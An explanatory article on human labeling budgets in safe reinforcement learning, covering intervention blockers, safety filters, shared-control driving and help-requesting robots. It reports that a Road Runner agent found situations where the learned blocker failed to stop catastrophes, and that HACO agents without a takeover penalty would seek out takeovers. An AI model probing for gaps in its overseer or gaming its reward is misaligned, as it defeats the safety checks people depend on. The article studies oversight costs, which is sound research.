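# How much human labeling safe reinforcement learning experiments have needed

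## What is a labeling budget, and how is it counted?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program being trained, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated robot or a driving simulator, receives a numerical score for what it does, and adjusts its behavior to score higher. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of the field that tries to limit the harm an agent does during training, after it, or both. Many of its methods need a formula for how unsafe each action is. When nobody can write that formula, people can judge safety instead by stopping the agent, marking its behavior as safe or unsafe, or picking the safer of two runs. The total amount of this supervision an experiment uses is its labeling budget. Researchers report it in such different units that the same session can look a thousand times larger in one paper than in another.

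### The agent and its constraint

At each time step the agent observes a state (for a car, its own position, heading and speed, and those of nearby vehicles) and takes an action, such as steering or braking. Its policy is the rule for choosing actions, usually a set of action probabilities for each state. The reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action, such as the distance gained along the road. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and a segment is a contiguous part of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines the return of a trajectory as the sum of its rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

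Safety enters through a separate cost function, which gives the unsafety of a state or action as a number. The standard formal setting, the constrained Markov decision process, asks for the policy that earns the most reward while its expected total cost stays at or below a threshold *d*:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

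Here π is the policy, τ a trajectory that the policy produces, *R* the reward and *C* the cost at step *t*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The constraint limits only the average cost per run, so a policy can meet it and still have some very unsafe runs. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) tests a method for learning costs from sparse labels on benchmark tasks where an unsafe step has a cost of 1, any other step has a cost of 0, and the threshold is 25. Without discounting, a policy that behaves perfectly in nine runs and spends 250 steps in unsafe states in the tenth meets the constraint, because its average cost is exactly 25 (250/10). A threshold of zero rules out such runs. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses a threshold of zero for some tasks and 35 or 40 for harder ones with obstacles.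 The constraint also describes the policy at the end of training, and Low and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still produce unsafe runs during early exploration.

### Why the cost sometimes comes from people

The reward for a driving agent is easy to write because it can simply be based on time to the destination. Chirra and colleagues argue that the cost is much harder to write, because it has to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and any other bad driving, and account for every vehicle and pedestrian in the scene. Even a good formula can take a lot of computation in a detailed simulator.

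Their own test environment, a simple highway simulator, illustrates the difficulty. Its built-in cost penalizes the agent for leaving the road, driving backward, speeding, or coming too close to another car. It defines "too close" by an ellipse around the agent's car, about 2.2 times as long along the road as across it (calculated from the published formula). The ellipse stays the same size at every speed, although a human passenger would want it to grow as the car goes faster.

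Low and colleagues give an example in which the threshold is as hard to specify as the cost. A car may have to leave its lane briefly to avoid a pothole or an animal. Time spent outside the lane is easy to measure, but two seconds outside it is acceptable at low speed around an obstacle and unacceptable on a clear road at high speed or in bad weather. A person watching the drive can still judge whether it was acceptable.

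Researchers can also infer the cost function from demonstrations by an expert who drives safely. But someone has to be able to give the demonstration, which takes more skill than judging behavior and is a problem when, for example, a robot arm and a human arm move differently.

### Interventions, labels and comparisons

Suppose a simulated car overtakes a slow truck on a two-lane road while another car is approaching, and returns to its lane with little room to spare. The labeler is the person who judges this maneuver, or the program that stands in for that person.

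In an intervention, the labeler acts while the agent is running, for example by stopping a car as it drifts toward the oncoming lane. Chirra and colleagues describe one earlier method in which the overseer ends the run when the agent is about to do something unsafe, and another in which the overseer takes control and guides the agent to a safe state. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) treats interventions as a form of correction, along with spoken instructions and physical pushes on a robot. Interventions can prevent the harm they teach the agent about, but they require somebody to watch the agent even when nothing is going wrong.

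With safe/unsafe labels, a person can watch a recording afterward and label the overtaking clip "unsafe" and the quiet stretch before it "safe". Kaufmann and colleagues call this kind of feedback critique, meaning an explicit judgment of one piece of behavior on its own. Studies use different rules for assigning the label. Chirra and colleagues have the labeler mark a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state, because they expect people to be less consistent when they have to count violations or go by overall impression. Low and colleagues ask at checkpoints whether the run *so far* has exceeded the tolerated total. One brief swerve makes a segment unsafe under the first rule, but the run may still be acceptable under the second.

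For a comparison, the labeler sees two clips, say the squeeze past the truck and another attempt in which the car waited behind it, and says which is safer. The usual way to turn such answers into a cost function is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats the choice as noisy. Written for costs, with *C*(τ) as the total cost of a clip:

$$P(\text{first is safer})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(C(\tau_1)-C(\tau_2)\big)}$$

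When two clips have equal cost, the probability is one half, and the larger the gap, the more predictable the answer. Kaufmann and colleagues report that comparisons are generally easier for people to give than ratings and less prone to bias and inconsistency, but that each one carries little information. Comparisons have a further limitation for safety because the formula uses only the difference between the two costs, so adding the same amount to both does not change the probability. A labeler can call one overtaking maneuver safer when both are reckless, and the answer alone does not show where acceptable driving begins.

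### One drive, counted several ways

A query is one request for a judgment, and a label is one recorded judgment. Their numbers can differ. Some comparison studies let people say that two clips are incomparable and then drop the pair, so the query takes time but yields no label. Conversely, a person who ranks four clips in response to one query implicitly compares six pairs.

The figures below are all calculated from one invented drive of 1,000 steps, played back at ten steps per second. The car behaves well except in steps 431 to 440, when it is in the oncoming lane with another vehicle close ahead.

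| Unit | Count | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories shown | 1 | The labeler sees the whole drive |
| Segment labels | 10 | One verdict per 100 steps |
| State labels | 1,000 | One verdict per step |
| Comparisons | 5 or 45 | Each segment used once, or every pair of segments judged |
| Interventions | 1 | The labeler steps in at step 431 and the drive then continues |
| Steps covered | 1,000 | Every step counts, whatever the number of verdicts |
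| Attention | at least 100 seconds | No pauses, no replays |

The number of steps covered varies least with the form of the feedback. It is also the natural starting point for estimating hours, since human time depends on how much a person has to watch and how long each piece takes. Playback time gives only the minimum. Separate verdicts on 1,000 frames that play in 100 seconds would take far longer than that.

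A paper can also reach 1,000 labels with fewer than 1,000 human verdicts. The method of Chirra and colleagues copies a segment's label onto every step in it. In the invented drive, ten verdicts become 1,000 labeled steps. Ninety of those labels are wrong, because only ten of the steps between 401 and 500 are unsafe but the whole segment is labeled "unsafe". With a single verdict on the whole drive, 990 would be wrong. The method relies on other drives to correct these errors. It ends up treating a step as unsafe only if steps like it appear more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Longer segments therefore need fewer verdicts per drive but tend to require more drives. They can also fail altogether. In the driving tasks, an untrained policy was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe, so Chirra and colleagues used one label per step.

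Checkpoint labels depend on one another. Low and colleagues treat a violation as irreversible, so once one checkpoint is labeled "violated", all later ones must be too. Ten checkpoints can therefore produce only 11 distinct patterns of answers, compared with 1,024 (2^10) for ten segments judged independently. This means ten checkpoint labels can carry at most about a third as much information as ten independent segment labels can.

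The discrepancies in published budgets are as large as those in the invented example. Chirra and colleagues count the trajectories shown to the labeler, which they call "queries". They report an average of 4,113 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and 3,867 for Car Goal, in which a simulated car must reach a target without hitting obstacles. By that count, the car needed slightly less labeling. But the robot received one label per 1,000-step run, while the car received one per step. Assuming full-length runs, that works out to about 4,100 labels for the robot and 3.9 million for the car.

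*TraCeS* also reports different numbers of labels as the same budget within a single experiment. Low and colleagues kept the budget at 1,000 labeled trajectories but varied the spacing of the checkpoints from 20 steps to 40 to 100. On a 1,000-step task, that works out to 50,000, 25,000 and 10,000 labels. Their trajectory counts cover the runs used to retrain the cost estimator during learning. In the main experiments, they also pretrained the estimator on an existing set of labeled runs, and the counts appear to exclude those labels.

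The query rate is the share of steps or trajectories on which the labeler has to judge or act, and it measures how selective a method is. Chirra and colleagues showed the labeler only trajectories with enough unfamiliar states, on the order of a thousand per experiment. The two methods they compared against received feedback on every trajectory, on the order of ten thousand. If the training runs were of similar length, these orders of magnitude suggest a query rate of roughly one in ten. A method with a low query rate can still need a large budget, since a long training run can produce a great many trajectories.

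Hours of labeling are the unit closest to what an employer would pay for, but papers often leave them out. Low and colleagues ran a small study in which a person watched a simulated robot and recorded whether it fell within 150 steps. They report 100 labeled trajectories for each random seed (a separate repetition of the training), but not how long the labeling took.

### Labelers that are programs

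In many of these experiments, the labels come not from a person but from a simulated labeler, a program that answers queries using the simulator's true cost function, which the researchers hide from the agent. In one benchmark task, a robot must circle an area without crossing two boundary lines, and the simulator assigns a cost of 1 for each step spent beyond them. To label a segment, the program checks whether any step in it incurred that cost. To compare two clips, it adds up each clip's score and picks the better one. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) calls such a program a scripted teacher and uses one that strictly follows the task reward. A safety version would pick the clip with the lower total cost.

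The terms for labelers can be misleading. Many papers call a labeling program an oracle, but Kaufmann and colleagues also use "oracle" for a human labeler. Chirra and colleagues use "evaluator" for either a person or a system, though in all their experiments it was a script.

Researchers have good reasons to label trajectories with a program instead of a person. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) notes that human labels take time and money, while a program can label enough data for a quantitative test. The main results for *TraCeS* cover 12 tasks with eight random seeds each, and the reported averages add up to about 458,000 labeled trajectories. At 30 seconds each, a person would need some 3,800 hours to label them, or about two years of full-time work. A program also gives the same answer every time, so another laboratory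 can repeat the experiment. Researchers who use one don't have to design an interface, wait for replies, or get an ethics review. Chirra and colleagues could answer "not applicable" to their conference's ethics review questions because their work involved no human subjects.

Researchers can deliberately make the program less perfect. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, includes simulated teachers that sometimes answer at random, give more weight to the end of a clip, or make occasional mistakes. How closely any of them matches a person is an open question, though *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that scripted teachers do not model human behavior exactly.

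## How much human time did it take to train a blocker?

Training a blocker took about four and a half hours of human time per game in the experiment that accounts for its labor most fully. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested a scheme they called Human Intervention RL (HIRL). Software agents learned three Atari video games while a person watched and stopped every action that was about to cause a catastrophe, meaning an outcome the overseer deems unacceptable even once. A classifier, the blocker, was then trained to imitate the person's decisions and replaced the person for the rest of training. It prevented every catastrophe in two of the games, but in the third the agent found ways past it.

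### Watching, imitating, taking over

In the first phase, a new agent starts to play, with the game slowed down so that a person can keep up. At every step the person sees the screen and the action the agent proposes. The person lets harmless actions through but replaces a catastrophic one with a safe one, and the agent then receives a penalty instead of its usual reward. The software stores each screen and proposed action with a yes-or-no label for whether the person blocked it. Every step gets a label, even when the person does nothing, so the query rate is 100% in this phase and zero afterward.

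The researchers then pause the game and train the blocker, a small neural network for images, on these labels. For each screen and action, it outputs a number between 0 and 1, and it blocks the action if that number exceeds a threshold. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a threshold so low that the blocker stops far too many actions, then raising it until the agent can learn the task, because a missed catastrophe can't be undone, while a needless block only makes the game harder to learn.

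In the last phase, the blocker takes the person's place and the game runs at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours. The blocker also has to replace each action it stops with a safe one, but it isn't trained to choose the replacement, so each label is only a yes or no. In Pong it always substitutes "up". In Space Invaders it lets the agent's move through but removes the shot. In Road Runner it makes the agent choose again.

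The blocker is never removed, because the agent can forget what it has learned about avoiding catastrophes. For comparison, the researchers trained agents that still received penalties after the person left but had no blocker. These agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on newer experience. (The term is unrelated to the catastrophes discussed here.) Once an agent learns to avoid a hazard, it stops receiving penalties for approaching it, and eventually it tries again. Even after mastering Pong, the blocked agent attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode, or about one every 83 episodes. The rate fell to 0.003 when the researchers froze the agent's learning, and to zero when they also made it always pick its preferred action. Using the labels only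 to penalize the agent would have wasted much of the person's time, because the agent kept forgetting what it learned from them.

### Four hours of Pong

In Pong, the researchers declared it a catastrophe if the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. That does no harm in the real game, but it makes a simple test. They calculated the human time, *C*, as

$$C = t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

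where *t* is the average time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the observation-to-catastrophe ratio, and *N* is the number of catastrophe examples the blocker needs. (These are attempts, since the person blocks them.) For Pong the three values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120. Multiplied out, they give 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours (arithmetic). The paper puts the Pong phase at 4 hours where it introduces the formula and the oversight phase at 4.5 hours elsewhere, so the two figures look like different roundings of the same session.

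Multiplying the last two factors gives the number of labels, 166 × 120 = 19,920. Only 120 of them, or 0.6%, mark a catastrophe, so the person spent nearly all of the four hours confirming that there was no catastrophe.

The time per observation cannot fall much below 0.1 seconds, according to Saunders and colleagues, because people react slowly. The number of examples needed depends on how varied the catastrophes are, and a forbidden strip at the bottom of a screen is a very simple hazard. The ratio ρ depends on the agent. An untrained agent causes catastrophes often, which keeps ρ low and leaves the labeler less to watch. After about 200,000 frames the Pong agent had mostly learned to avoid the strip, and ρ had climbed from 166 to around 100,000. The person therefore has to label early, and if catastrophes are rare from the start, the same formula gives months of watching.

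The overseers were two of the paper's four authors, William Saunders and Girish Sastry. They had helped decide what counted as a catastrophe, so they could settle doubtful cases themselves and didn't need the training that hired labelers would have needed. The researchers also chose catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment with a single action, which takes no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past.

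The 4.5 hours also exclude some of the work. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, the researchers later rechecked the labels by reviewing episodes and checking individual frames where the blocker disagreed with the person. They give a time for only one of these sessions, so the true total for those two games is higher by an unknown amount.

### Results in the three games

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play both well.

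Space Invaders nearly required far more labeling time. The catastrophe in that game was shooting one's own defensive barriers, which stand on the left, in the middle and on the right of the screen. The agent always starts on the left. After it was penalized for hitting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of it and didn't go near the other two for many episodes, so the blocker would have had no examples of the agent shooting those. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have had to label for 70 hours to get them. Instead, they started some episodes with the agent in the center or on the right, and returned to the normal start once the labeling was over.

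With that change, the job took about 4 hours, according to a short conference version that Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) published under the same title. The overseer labeled approximately 40,000 frames in that time, or one every 0.36 seconds (arithmetic), more than twice the pace in Pong. The conference version also estimates that having a human supervise all 5 million frames of training "at this rate" would have taken 125 hours, but at 0.36 seconds per frame it would have taken 500 hours (arithmetic). The fourfold difference may arise because the agent chose one action for every four frames, so 5 million frames would include only 1.25 million decisions. Depending on which count is right, the blocker cut the human time to about 1/31 or 1/125 of what full supervision would have needed (arithmetic).

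Road Runner, in which the player runs from a coyote, was harder because the catastrophe, losing a life on the first level, can happen in many ways. The first blocker, trained on 20,000 labeled frames, worked well early on. But after the agent had trained for about 16 million frames, its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. It had reached situations unlike any in the labeled frames, and the blocker failed to detect the danger. Because some deaths lead to a higher score, training the agent to score points had also led it to find situations where the blocker failed.

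The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight. Twenty minutes works out to 0.06 seconds per frame, too little to judge every frame again, so they must have searched selectively for mistakes. The correction added about 7% to the original 4.5 hours of labeling and cut deaths by a factor of 20. Wrong labels therefore caused part of what had looked like a shortage of labels, even though the people labeling had written the definition. However, the agent's search for weak spots is partly random, so luck may explain some of the difference between the two blockers.

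The corrected blocker still let through about 100 deaths per million frames (a calculated figure). This failed the standard the researchers had set, and they do not estimate how many more hours would have fixed the blocker.

### One blocker for several agents

A blocker is separate from the agent it guards, so a laboratory can reuse it with other agents. The labeling time per agent is then the total labeling time divided by the number of agents. For the Pong blocker, that would be 53 minutes each for five agents or 13 minutes each for twenty. Researchers commonly try many algorithms and settings on the same task, so using a blocker with this many agents is realistic.

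In Pong, Saunders and colleagues collected the labels while watching an agent trained with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then tested the same blocker on A3C agents with different networks and settings, and on an agent trained with a different algorithm, Double DQN. The most demanding test was an agent that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden strip, since it actively tried to enter it. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game.

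But the strip is in the same place whichever agent is playing, and a paddle approaches it in much the same way every time. Reusing a blocker may be harder when the hazard is more varied, as in Road Runner, where even a single agent's behavior changed so much during training that the labeled examples no longer represented it. For such cases, Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for another round of labeling whenever the agent's behavior starts to shift. Each new agent could then need its own round, and the labeling time per agent would never fall below the time that round takes.

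### Fewer steps, faster labels

Later researchers tried to reduce the human time needed by using model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to predict how its environment will respond and uses the predictions to plan. Such an agent generally needs less experience to learn a task, so a person has less to watch.

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) describes a hybrid of this kind. A person blocks unsafe actions for the first 25 episodes, up to 1,000 steps, and then a blocker takes over. In two tests the hybrid agent caused 7 and 22 catastrophes, compared with 54 and 157 for the agents it was tested against, a reduction of about 86% in both cases (arithmetic). The paper reports the human's work in steps, not hours. At the Pong overseer's 0.8 seconds per observation, 1,000 steps would take about 13 minutes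 (arithmetic).

The 2019 experiment also measured the blocker's accuracy and recall (the share of real catastrophes it catches) after 500 to 2,000 labeled steps. Recall is the more useful measure because, on the Pong labels, a blocker that never blocked anything would be 99.4% accurate (arithmetic) but have a recall of zero.

Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced a method called MBHI in *Look Before You Leap*. Before each action, the agent uses its learned model to predict the likely consequences. A group of blockers, trained on blocking decisions like those in HIRL, checks the predicted states, and if any is a catastrophe, the agent looks for a safer plan. MBHI can therefore deal with dangers that nobody could avert at the last moment, without needing a labeler skilled enough to foresee them. Xu and colleagues report fewer catastrophes with MBHI than with the methods they compared it to, including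 HIRL.

They estimate that the human time was about 3 hours for two simple tasks and about 5 hours for a harder one. The simple tasks were PuckWorld, in which a puck moves around a flat surface, and Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. The harder one was Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. These totals are similar to those for Atari, but they are based on a rate of about 0.1 seconds per label. The table shows how much the totals depend on that rate. Figures with an asterisk are calculated, and the last column assumes that every label takes as long as it did in Pong.

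| Task | Labels | Seconds per label | Reported time | Time at 0.8 s per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19,920* | 0.8 | 4 to 4.5 hours | 4.4 hours* |
| Space Invaders | about 40,000 | 0.36* | 4 hours | 8.9 hours* |
| Road Runner | 20,000 | 0.81* | 4.5 hours, plus 20 minutes of corrections | 4.4 hours* |
| PuckWorld and Reacher | about 108,000* | 0.1 | about 3 hours | 24 hours* |
| Ant | about 180,000* | 0.1 | about 5 hours | 40 hours* |

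MBHI used five to nine times as many labels as HIRL did in Pong, and took a similar number of hours only because each label takes an eighth of the time. That time, a tenth of a second, is the minimum that Saunders and colleagues had set for human labeling. Nobody makes ten separate decisions a second for three hours, but a person could watch a recording at ten frames per second and hold down a key whenever the agent is in danger. The labels would then lag behind the picture. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the first three frames of every dangerous stretch would have the wrong label.

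It is also unclear whether a person did the labeling. Xu and colleagues write about human labor but never say who gave the labels, and the catastrophes in their tasks follow simple geometric rules that a program could check instantly. The 3 and 5 hours may be time someone actually worked, or they may have been calculated from the number of labels. It is safest to treat them as the least time a person would need.

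MBHI's more useful contribution to reducing human time is its way of lowering ρ. Xu and colleagues started episodes with the agent near obstacles, so that it hit them sooner and more often. This is a more deliberate version of the change of starting position that rescued the Space Invaders experiment. They also withheld penalties during labeling. In HIRL, each penalty teaches the agent to avoid the catastrophe, which leaves the labeler with fewer examples of catastrophes per hour. Without penalties, the agent keeps making beginner's mistakes for as long as the labeler needs them. By the formula, halving ρ in Pong from 166 to 83 would have cut the session from 4.4 hours to 2.2.

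Both measures have drawbacks. An agent that has never been penalized still tries dangerous actions when the blocker takes over, so safety depends entirely on the blocker from the start. Starting next to an obstacle is harmless in a simulator, but with a real robot every mistake by the overseer causes a collision.

### From blocking to labeling recordings

In more recent work with real robots, people mostly label recordings instead of intervening live, and the work tends to report the number of trajectories, whereas HIRL reported hours. The method most similar to the blocker is a safety filter, software that overrides a robot's controller when it predicts a failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one for a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of candy without spilling it. They recorded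 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of successful pickups and 150 in which the operator spilled the candy. Then they labeled by hand the images in which something had visibly gone wrong.

This judgment is easier than the one the Atari overseers made, because the labeler marks the spill itself and does not have to recognize the moment just before it. The software then uses a learned model of how the scene develops to compute the earlier states from which the robot can no longer avoid a failure. In a simulated test with toppling blocks, the classifier trained on the labels detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over, while the computed filter detected it at step 14, when they began to tip.

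In exchange, the method gives up safety during data collection. In HIRL, an overseer prevents the catastrophes that the blocker learns from. Here, somebody had to spill the candy 150 times, though spilled candy does little harm.

Nakamura and colleagues don't report the labeling time, and any estimate depends heavily on how the person worked. If we assume each trajectory lasted ten seconds, playing all of them once would take 3.6 hours. The cameras recorded 15 images per second, so the trajectories would contain 195,000 images, and judging each image separately at the Pong pace would take 43 hours.

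In the candy experiment, the researchers reused the same filter, with no new labels, for a person steering the arm by remote control and for two controllers that had learned from demonstrations, one careful and one careless. The careful controller spilled one piece of candy over 15 runs, both with and without the filter. For the careless one, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, which is consistent with a drop from 11 runs in 15 to 4. One set of labels therefore worked for three different users on a physical robot, though less reliably than the blocker in Pong. Both controllers had finished learning before the filter was applied, so the experiment does not show how well it would work on an agent that keeps changing, as the agent did when the first blocker failed in Road Runner.

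Nakamura and colleagues expected that software could take over the labeling too, and later filters have gone in that direction. *AnySafe* (2025) uses 300 labeled trajectories and 4,000 labeled images for a robot that sweeps objects across a table, and a formula computed the labels from the objects' positions in the image. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) includes a prompt for judging whether the robot violated a safety constraint in a sequence of images, which suggests an AI model did the labeling. In both cases, people spend almost no time per label, but they still have to write the rule or prompt and check the results.

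In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) automated most of the interventions while training a robot arm on five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. A second learning system determines when the robot needs help and provides it, either by steering the arm back toward a demonstrated path or by running a scripted plan. This system is not a blocker in the HIRL sense, because it does not imitate a person's blocking decisions. A person stays on hand to take over in an emergency. People controlled the robot for 0.77% of the training steps on average, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL, an earlier method that relies on an operator for all corrections.

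That percentage leaves out time a person spent watching without taking control. The longest training run, in which the arm moved a ring, took 131 minutes, and a person was in control for 0.30% of it, or about 24 seconds (calculated assuming steps of equal length). If somebody had to be ready to step in throughout, the human time needed was closer to 131 minutes than to 24 seconds. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* describes a 2025 experiment that also let a person take over, and it counts the whole period as supervision, about 7 minutes for 2,000 steps. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that total oversight can even grow while takeovers become rarer, because people spend more time labeling outcomes, auditing results and maintaining the checking software.

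## How often must a person step in when the agent shares control or asks for help?

With two methods tested in driving simulators, people took control for 6% to 48% of the steps but had to watch all of them. Unlike Human Intervention RL, these experiments did not train a blocker to replace the person, so the person's work shrinks only as the agent improves. Other researchers have the agent ask for help when it expects to need it. In two simulated robot tasks, this cut interventions to about one per 25,000 steps, although a program answered the requests instead of a person.

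### Sharing the wheel

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, had a person at a steering wheel supervise a simulated car as it learned to drive. In their method, HACO, the agent drives until the person sees danger, presses a paddle beside the wheel and takes over. At every step of a takeover, the software records both the person's action and the one the agent would have taken.

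The agent learns from the recorded pairs, without any reward or access to the simulator's collision cost. Training raises the estimated value of the person's action, lowers that of the agent's, and spreads these values back to earlier steps, so the agent also learns which situations lead to a takeover. When the person does not intervene, the agent gets a bonus for varying its actions, which makes it explore whatever the person permits.

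On its own, this would teach the agent to provoke takeovers, because the states in which a person drives end up with high values. HACO therefore charges the agent a cost for each takeover:

$$C(s,a_n)=1-\frac{a_n^{\top}a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

Here *a*ₙ is the agent's action and *a*ₕ the person's, each written as a vector of steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if the two point the same way and 2 if they are opposite, and it applies only at the first step of a takeover. It depends on direction because people react late. By the time the person grabs the wheel, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and a simpler, fixed penalty would punish the correction.

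Li and colleagues tested two versions of the agent with a person at the wheel. With no penalty, the agent drove straight for the edge of the road. With a fixed penalty of 1, the car never left its starting point. Both versions had a success rate of zero.

The full method took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps per session, averaged over three sessions with one person in each. The person drove for 8,316 of those steps (28%), or about 14 minutes if every step took the same time. The takeover rate fell gradually during training, but Li and colleagues plot it without stating the starting and final rates. On roads not used in training, the trained agent reached its destination in 83% of test runs, compared with 98% for a human driver.

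The car had about 30 collisions during training, or about one every 100 seconds, even with a person's hands on the wheel. The best agent trained without a person was penalized for collisions, and it needed a million steps and had 2,768 collisions to reach a similar success rate of 82%. Most of this 92-fold difference comes from the shorter training, since HACO used 33 times fewer steps and had only about 2.8 times fewer collisions per step (calculated).

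When the person took over less often but drove for longer each time, the agent's success rate dropped to 40%, though Li and colleagues tried this only once.

### The same method with a keyboard

The 28% did not hold in another setup. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) compares HACO with a successor, PVP, with a real person supervising every run. Under HACO, the person used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel and had to drive for 48% of 40,000 steps, yet the agent succeeded in only 14% of test runs. Its 130 collisions work out to 3.3 per 1,000 steps, compared with 2.8 for the agent that trained alone. These HACO figures appear to come from a single session, so the person, the keyboard or chance could explain the gap from 28%.

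PVP uses a simpler rule. In each takeover, it sets the value of the person's action to +1 and the value of the agent's action to −1. It also draws half of every training batch from takeovers, so that they still influence training after they become rare. The person drove for 37% of the steps, and the agent reached an 86% success rate.

PVP's agent also acts without random variation, because people found it tiring to monitor and correct a car that moved erratically. When the researchers restored the variation in CARLA, another driving simulator, the number of steps the person had to drive rose from 6,600 to 12,300, and the success rate fell from 73% to 20%.

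An agent can also need few takeovers and still perform poorly or be stressful to supervise. In CARLA, HACO needed 4,800 steps of human driving, fewer than PVP, but its agent succeeded in 40% of test runs. Participants also found HACO more stressful, rating it 2.3 and PVP 4.7 on a scale where 5 meant the least stressful.

### Stop signals

A stop signal asks less of a person than a takeover, because the person only has to end the run. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, had an agent work out from such signals which places are dangerous. They model the chance of a stop as

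$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-\exp\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big)$$

where *c* is the danger at each step if the agent continues from state *s* under policy π. The two parameters α and γ describe how cautious the overseer is. With larger values, the overseer stops the agent earlier, before it reaches the hazard. The agent uses the formula in reverse, estimating which danger values would best explain the stops it has received.

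The agent also learns from runs in which nobody stopped it, but a run without a stop is evidence of safety only if the overseer was watching. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a person who gives emergency stops usually observes the whole episode.

Poletti and colleagues trained the agent with 1,000 feedback signals, ten in each of 100 rounds, all from a program that followed the formula. People took part only in a separate check of the formula, in which 100 volunteers watched nine videos of 5,000 steps each and said whether and when they would have stopped the agent. The paper plots the results for four of the videos, and in three of those the formula could match the typical human stopping time. The paper doesn't report how long the volunteers spent, and the experiment doesn't show how many times a person would have needed to stop the agent.

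Each stop also provides relatively little information. It indicates that ending a run at that point was better than letting it continue, so it compares the run only with its own beginning. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a complete set of comparisons between runs leaves less doubt about the weights than a complete set of stops. The proof does not establish how many answers of either kind a person would have to give.

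### A budget for requests

Unlike the methods so far, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot, rather than the person, decide when the person should step in, within a budget that the user sets in advance. The method is imitation learning, in which the robot copies a person's actions, rather than reinforcement learning, but the paper measures the person's work unusually carefully.

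The robot requests help in states that are unfamiliar or risky. To measure unfamiliarity, the software trains five versions of the policy on different samples of the person's actions and checks how much the versions disagree. To measure risk, it estimates how likely the robot is to finish the task from its current state. With a budget of 1%, it sets the thresholds for unfamiliarity and risk so that only 1% of the states visited so far exceed each one. After a request, the person stays in control until the robot's proposed actions are close to the person's and the risk is low.

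In a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, a robot using ThriftyDAgger asked for help 84 times in 10,000 steps, close to its budget for requests. But the person controlled it for 4,153 steps, or 42% (calculated by subtracting the 2,687 steps of demonstrations recorded beforehand from the published total). With HG-DAgger, an earlier method in which the person chooses when to intervene, the person intervened more often, 124 times, but controlled the robot for only 1,705 steps. ThriftyDAgger's robot learned more, succeeding on its own in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger.

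Which method is cheaper depends on the cost of interrupting somebody. Hoque and colleagues define the burden as

$$B = C\,(L+I)$$

where *C* is the number of switches to human control, *L* is the time lost in each switch, and *I* is the average number of steps the person then controls. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is cheaper than HG-DAgger only if a switch costs more than about 61 steps (arithmetic). The formula ignores the time a person spends watching, however, which is the main cost of HG-DAgger.

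Hoque and colleagues also trained a surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs. The person made 347 of the 1,500 moves during training (calculated from reported figures), which would take about 6 minutes at the reported pace of one move per second. Counting only these interventions would leave out the 25 demonstrations recorded beforehand, which took 1,381 moves, about four times as many.

### Asking for help after the fact

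Some mistakes, such as knocking an object off the table, leave a robot stuck until someone helps. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) call these situations irreversible states in *When to Ask for Help*. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognize them. When the classifier estimates a less than 50% chance that the current state is reversible, the agent takes random actions for a while to gather more examples, then requests a reset. The agent also learns to avoid irreversible states, because PAINT gives them a lower value than any other outcome.

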